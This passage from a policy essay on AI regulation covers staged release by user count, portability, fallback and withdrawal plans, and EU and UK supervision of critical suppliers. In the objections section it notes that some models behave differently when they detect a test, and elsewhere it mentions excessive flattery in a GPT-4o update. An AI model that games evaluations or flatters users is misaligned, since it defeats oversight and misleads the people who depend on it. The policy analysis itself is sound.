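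But Anthropic both set the condition for general release and decided that it had met it. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The company had tested the filters extensively by attacking them, and its confidence may have been justified. Still, nine weeks is a short time to solve a problem that no developer had solved before, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. No public body had the power to block the release. In April, Platformer complained in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the company was making such decisions in an environment "barely regulated at all".

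A regulator could keep most of this design but change who decides. Before each stage began, the developer would write down the condition for moving to the next, and an outside tester would judge whether it was met.

### Portability, fallbacks and withdrawal plans

Portability is a customer's ability to take data and work to another supplier. When India closed most of Paytm Payments Bank, another bank took over the payment addresses that shops' customers knew, so the shops could keep using them. For a person who uses an AI assistant, the equivalent is a file of saved conversations and preferences that a rival assistant can read. A firm also needs the instructions it gave the old model and tests to check whether the new one does the job.

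A portability rule should include a time limit. The US Defense Department found a replacement for Claude within hours but took seven months to move its work. A regulator could ask hospitals and tax offices to show that they can switch to another system within, say, six weeks.

Rival suppliers also need spare capacity to take on the new customers. If a company that handles 40% of all AI requests stops, the remaining suppliers have to handle 67% more. Chips are scarce, so they probably could not do this overnight. The regulator would need an agreed order of priority, with hospitals near the top and casual personal uses near the bottom.

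Portability does not help when an order covers every comparable model or when several suppliers fail together. In those cases, customers need a fallback, such as older software, a small model on their own machines, or staff who can still do the work by hand. A large cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank now recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions.

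A fallback that has never been tested may fail, and large banks' resolution plans have the same weakness. British rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector, set out in the PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties*, therefore provide for exercises that simulate a "severe but plausible" incident. An insurer could go further and switch off its AI for one working day a year. It would lose some output but learn how much of the work its staff could still do. If many organisations did this and reported the results, regulators would have the best measure so far of how much people depend on AI. Hospitals would have to be more careful and might switch off AI in one department at a time.

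The supplier needs its own plan for taking a model out of use. It should choose in advance an earlier model that customers would go back to, and keep that model running. Kenya's 2014 rules lack such a fallback, as they would return M-Pesa customers' money without giving them another way to pay. The plan should also list functions that the supplier can switch off separately. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is far too long if the model turns out to help people make weapons. Switching off one function can take just hours, and most customers may not notice.

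Regulators may be able to use the payment system to restrict AI agents that spend money. In a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton suggests registering the electronic wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend, and preparing to cut them off in an emergency. The caps would limit losses much as M-Pesa's payment caps did, and officials could loosen them if the risks proved smaller than feared. Denton goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, because an agent that breaks into other companies' computers may never need to pay anyone.

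### Supervising critical suppliers

DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, has applied since January 2025. When a bank buys technology for an important function, DORA requires the contract to give the bank and its supervisor full rights to inspect the supplier, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. These requirements apply whether or not the authorities have designated the supplier as critical, so they should already cover a bank that buys an AI model directly from its developer for an important function.

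Designation adds direct supervision by one of the three EU authorities, which becomes the supplier's lead overseer. The overseer can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes to its security, contract terms or use of subcontractors. It also checks how easily customers can move their data and software elsewhere.

The overseer cannot order the supplier to stop. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation, and the overseer can publicise a refusal, according to Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022). As a last resort, national supervisors can then order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, but must give the banks enough time to carry out their exit plans. This is a practical way to restrict a foreign company because supervisors have direct authority over banks. The law also bars financial firms from using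 a designated supplier from outside the EU if it has not set up a subsidiary there within 12 months. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited.

OpenAI and Anthropic are still not on the EU's list of critical suppliers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The law lets a supplier ask for designation and gives the authorities six months to decide. A company might well want designation, since banks may prefer a supplier that a public body inspects.

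The UK Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two financial regulators supervise them together. The first four, the cloud and technology businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under supervision on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

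Google is on both lists because of its cloud business, though it also develops frontier models. British supervision covers only specific services that many financial firms rely on, so it would cover Google's AI models only if they count among those services.

The case for adding AI developers is getting stronger. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 53% of financial firms' most important systems use AI from outside suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use expands.

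British regulators can ban a designated supplier from serving financial firms if it breaks the rules. But they must first be satisfied that the ban will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regime exists for suppliers whose failure could affect many firms at once, so an immediate and complete ban would seldom pass that test. A ban that covers only new contracts might pass, as might one that takes effect after customers have moved to other suppliers.

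Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running. The FCA says that designation is different from authorisation and that supervision covers only the resilience of the services. An inspector could therefore be satisfied with a model that never breaks down, even if it helps criminals write malicious software. The regimes also leave out hospitals, schools and tax offices, which may depend on the same suppliers. The regimes are still worth copying in those sectors, because inspection rights and exit plans make it easier for a separate safety regulator to restrict a model later.

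### From 100,000 users to 100 million

Suppose a developer wants to launch an assistant that answers questions, reads customers' email and makes purchases for them. The regulator authorises it in four stages. The thresholds are invented for this example.

| Users allowed | What the developer must show first | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Independent tests for dangerous abilities, records that inspectors can read, a shutdown that works | Refuse, or stop the service the same day |
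| 1 million | What went wrong in the first stage, and whether the tests had predicted it | Stop the service within days, or freeze sign-ups |
| 10 million | Customers can move to other suppliers, and important users have tested their fallbacks | Freeze sign-ups, ban one use, or return everyone to an earlier version |
| 100 million | A rehearsed withdrawal, and rivals with enough spare capacity | All of these, or a withdrawal over several months, with an overnight stop kept for grave danger |

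At the first step, users lose nothing from a refusal, so the regulator has as much leverage as Kenya's central bank had in early 2007. It should then settle inspection rights, the suspension power and the expiry date. By the third step, the assistant is part of people's work, and the developer has to show that those people could manage without it.

The simple model of when a threat is believable gives a rough idea of how strict the later steps must be. Suppose each user who cannot switch loses $1 a day, and the regulator wants a 30-day suspension to cost users no more than $100 million in total. With a million users, the suspension would cost $30 million even if nobody could switch. With 10 million users, at most a third can be unable to switch. With 100 million, the limit is one in 30, which few services would meet.

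That ceiling is probably too strict for a large service, because the harm that a suspension prevents may also grow with the number of users. If the regulator instead accepts an average cost of $10 per user, the limit stays at a third regardless of the service's size. A three-day suspension instead of a 30-day one would keep the average cost within $10 even if nobody could switch, so a developer that can repair faults quickly has less to prove.

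The regulator also needs a rule for when the service reaches a threshold before anyone has made a decision. Freezing sign-ups is the natural choice, because existing users lose nothing. But a freeze of 507 days, the FDA's average for reviewing a tobacco product, could ruin a small company. One solution is to lift the freeze automatically after, say, 60 days unless independent testers have reported a dangerous ability.

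People who use the model through another company's software have to count as users. Otherwise the developer could stay below 100,000 customers while supplying a search engine that has a billion users. Publishing the model's files would skip every stage and end the regulator's power to suspend the model, so it needs a separate, stricter decision.

Developers release new versions too often for a regulator to take each one through four stages. A developer could instead repeat the independent tests and then try each version on 1% of its users, who could go back to the old one. For a developer with 100 million users, the trial would include a million people. Such a trial might have exposed the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update before everyone received the update.

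### Objections to approval before release

Tests before release miss real harms, partly because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Staged release is a good way to catch harms that strike users at random. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, about ten people in the first 100,000 will suffer it, and someone will probably notice. Staged release works less well for rarer harms. A fault that harms one user in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100,000 users and about a 63% chance among the first million. Staged release is weakest against a harm that one malicious person could do to everybody else. That person might be among the first hundred users or might not turn up for three years, so a first stage without incidents is very weak evidence of safety. Testing at release also doesn't protect anyone from a model that its developer is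 already using internally.

Delay also harms the people a new system would have helped. M-Pesa helped many poor households, which would have gone without that help if it had waited years for a law. A better AI model might find illnesses that doctors miss or do work that people cannot afford to pay for. Supporters of approval can reply that most users would keep the earlier model in the meantime, so they would lose only the improvement.

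This is a fair reply if the review is short. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the old one. A 60-day review then costs them about $1.6 billion. If the review has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, the disaster must cost more than $164 billion to justify the wait. An engineered epidemic could easily cost that much, but bad tax advice could not. If the review takes 507 days, the threshold rises to about $1.4 trillion. These numbers are invented, but they are some reason to keep compulsory review short and limit it to dangers on that scale. The reply fails altogether for a product with no earlier version, such as M-Pesa in Kenya.

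Requiring approval can also protect companies that are already large. They can afford lawyers and testers, and lawmakers may exempt the products they already sell, as American chemical law did. Staging the requirements partly addresses this problem, because a start-up faces the cheapest ones first and the most expensive only when it has tens of millions of users.

The reply is weak for start-ups with very capable models, because they would have to pay for tests of dangerous abilities before they had any income. A public testing centre that was free for small firms would help. The reply is also weak if ChatGPT and Gemini can keep their users without passing any of the four stages that newcomers must pass. Existing services would need a deadline for meeting the same conditions, much as banks had until 2019 to raise their capital. A regulator is unlikely to enforce that deadline by switching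 off ChatGPT, so it would need a smaller penalty, such as a freeze on new customers.

The last objection is that foreign rivals will release their systems without waiting to meet the same conditions. A government can require them to meet those conditions before selling in its market. This works for the United States or the EU, because developers would be very reluctant to lose customers there. It works poorly for Kenya or even Britain, because a developer can launch elsewhere first, and people in those countries can still reach the model through a VPN.

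Supporters can add that China already requires approval before a public launch, so American companies would not be alone in waiting. But much of China's process is about political content, and approval at release does nothing to slow a foreign government or company that builds a dangerous model for its own use. Supporters' replies about foreign competition are their weakest. A country acting alone can protect its own users from some dangerous products, but it would need agreements with other governments to protect them from models built and used elsewhere.
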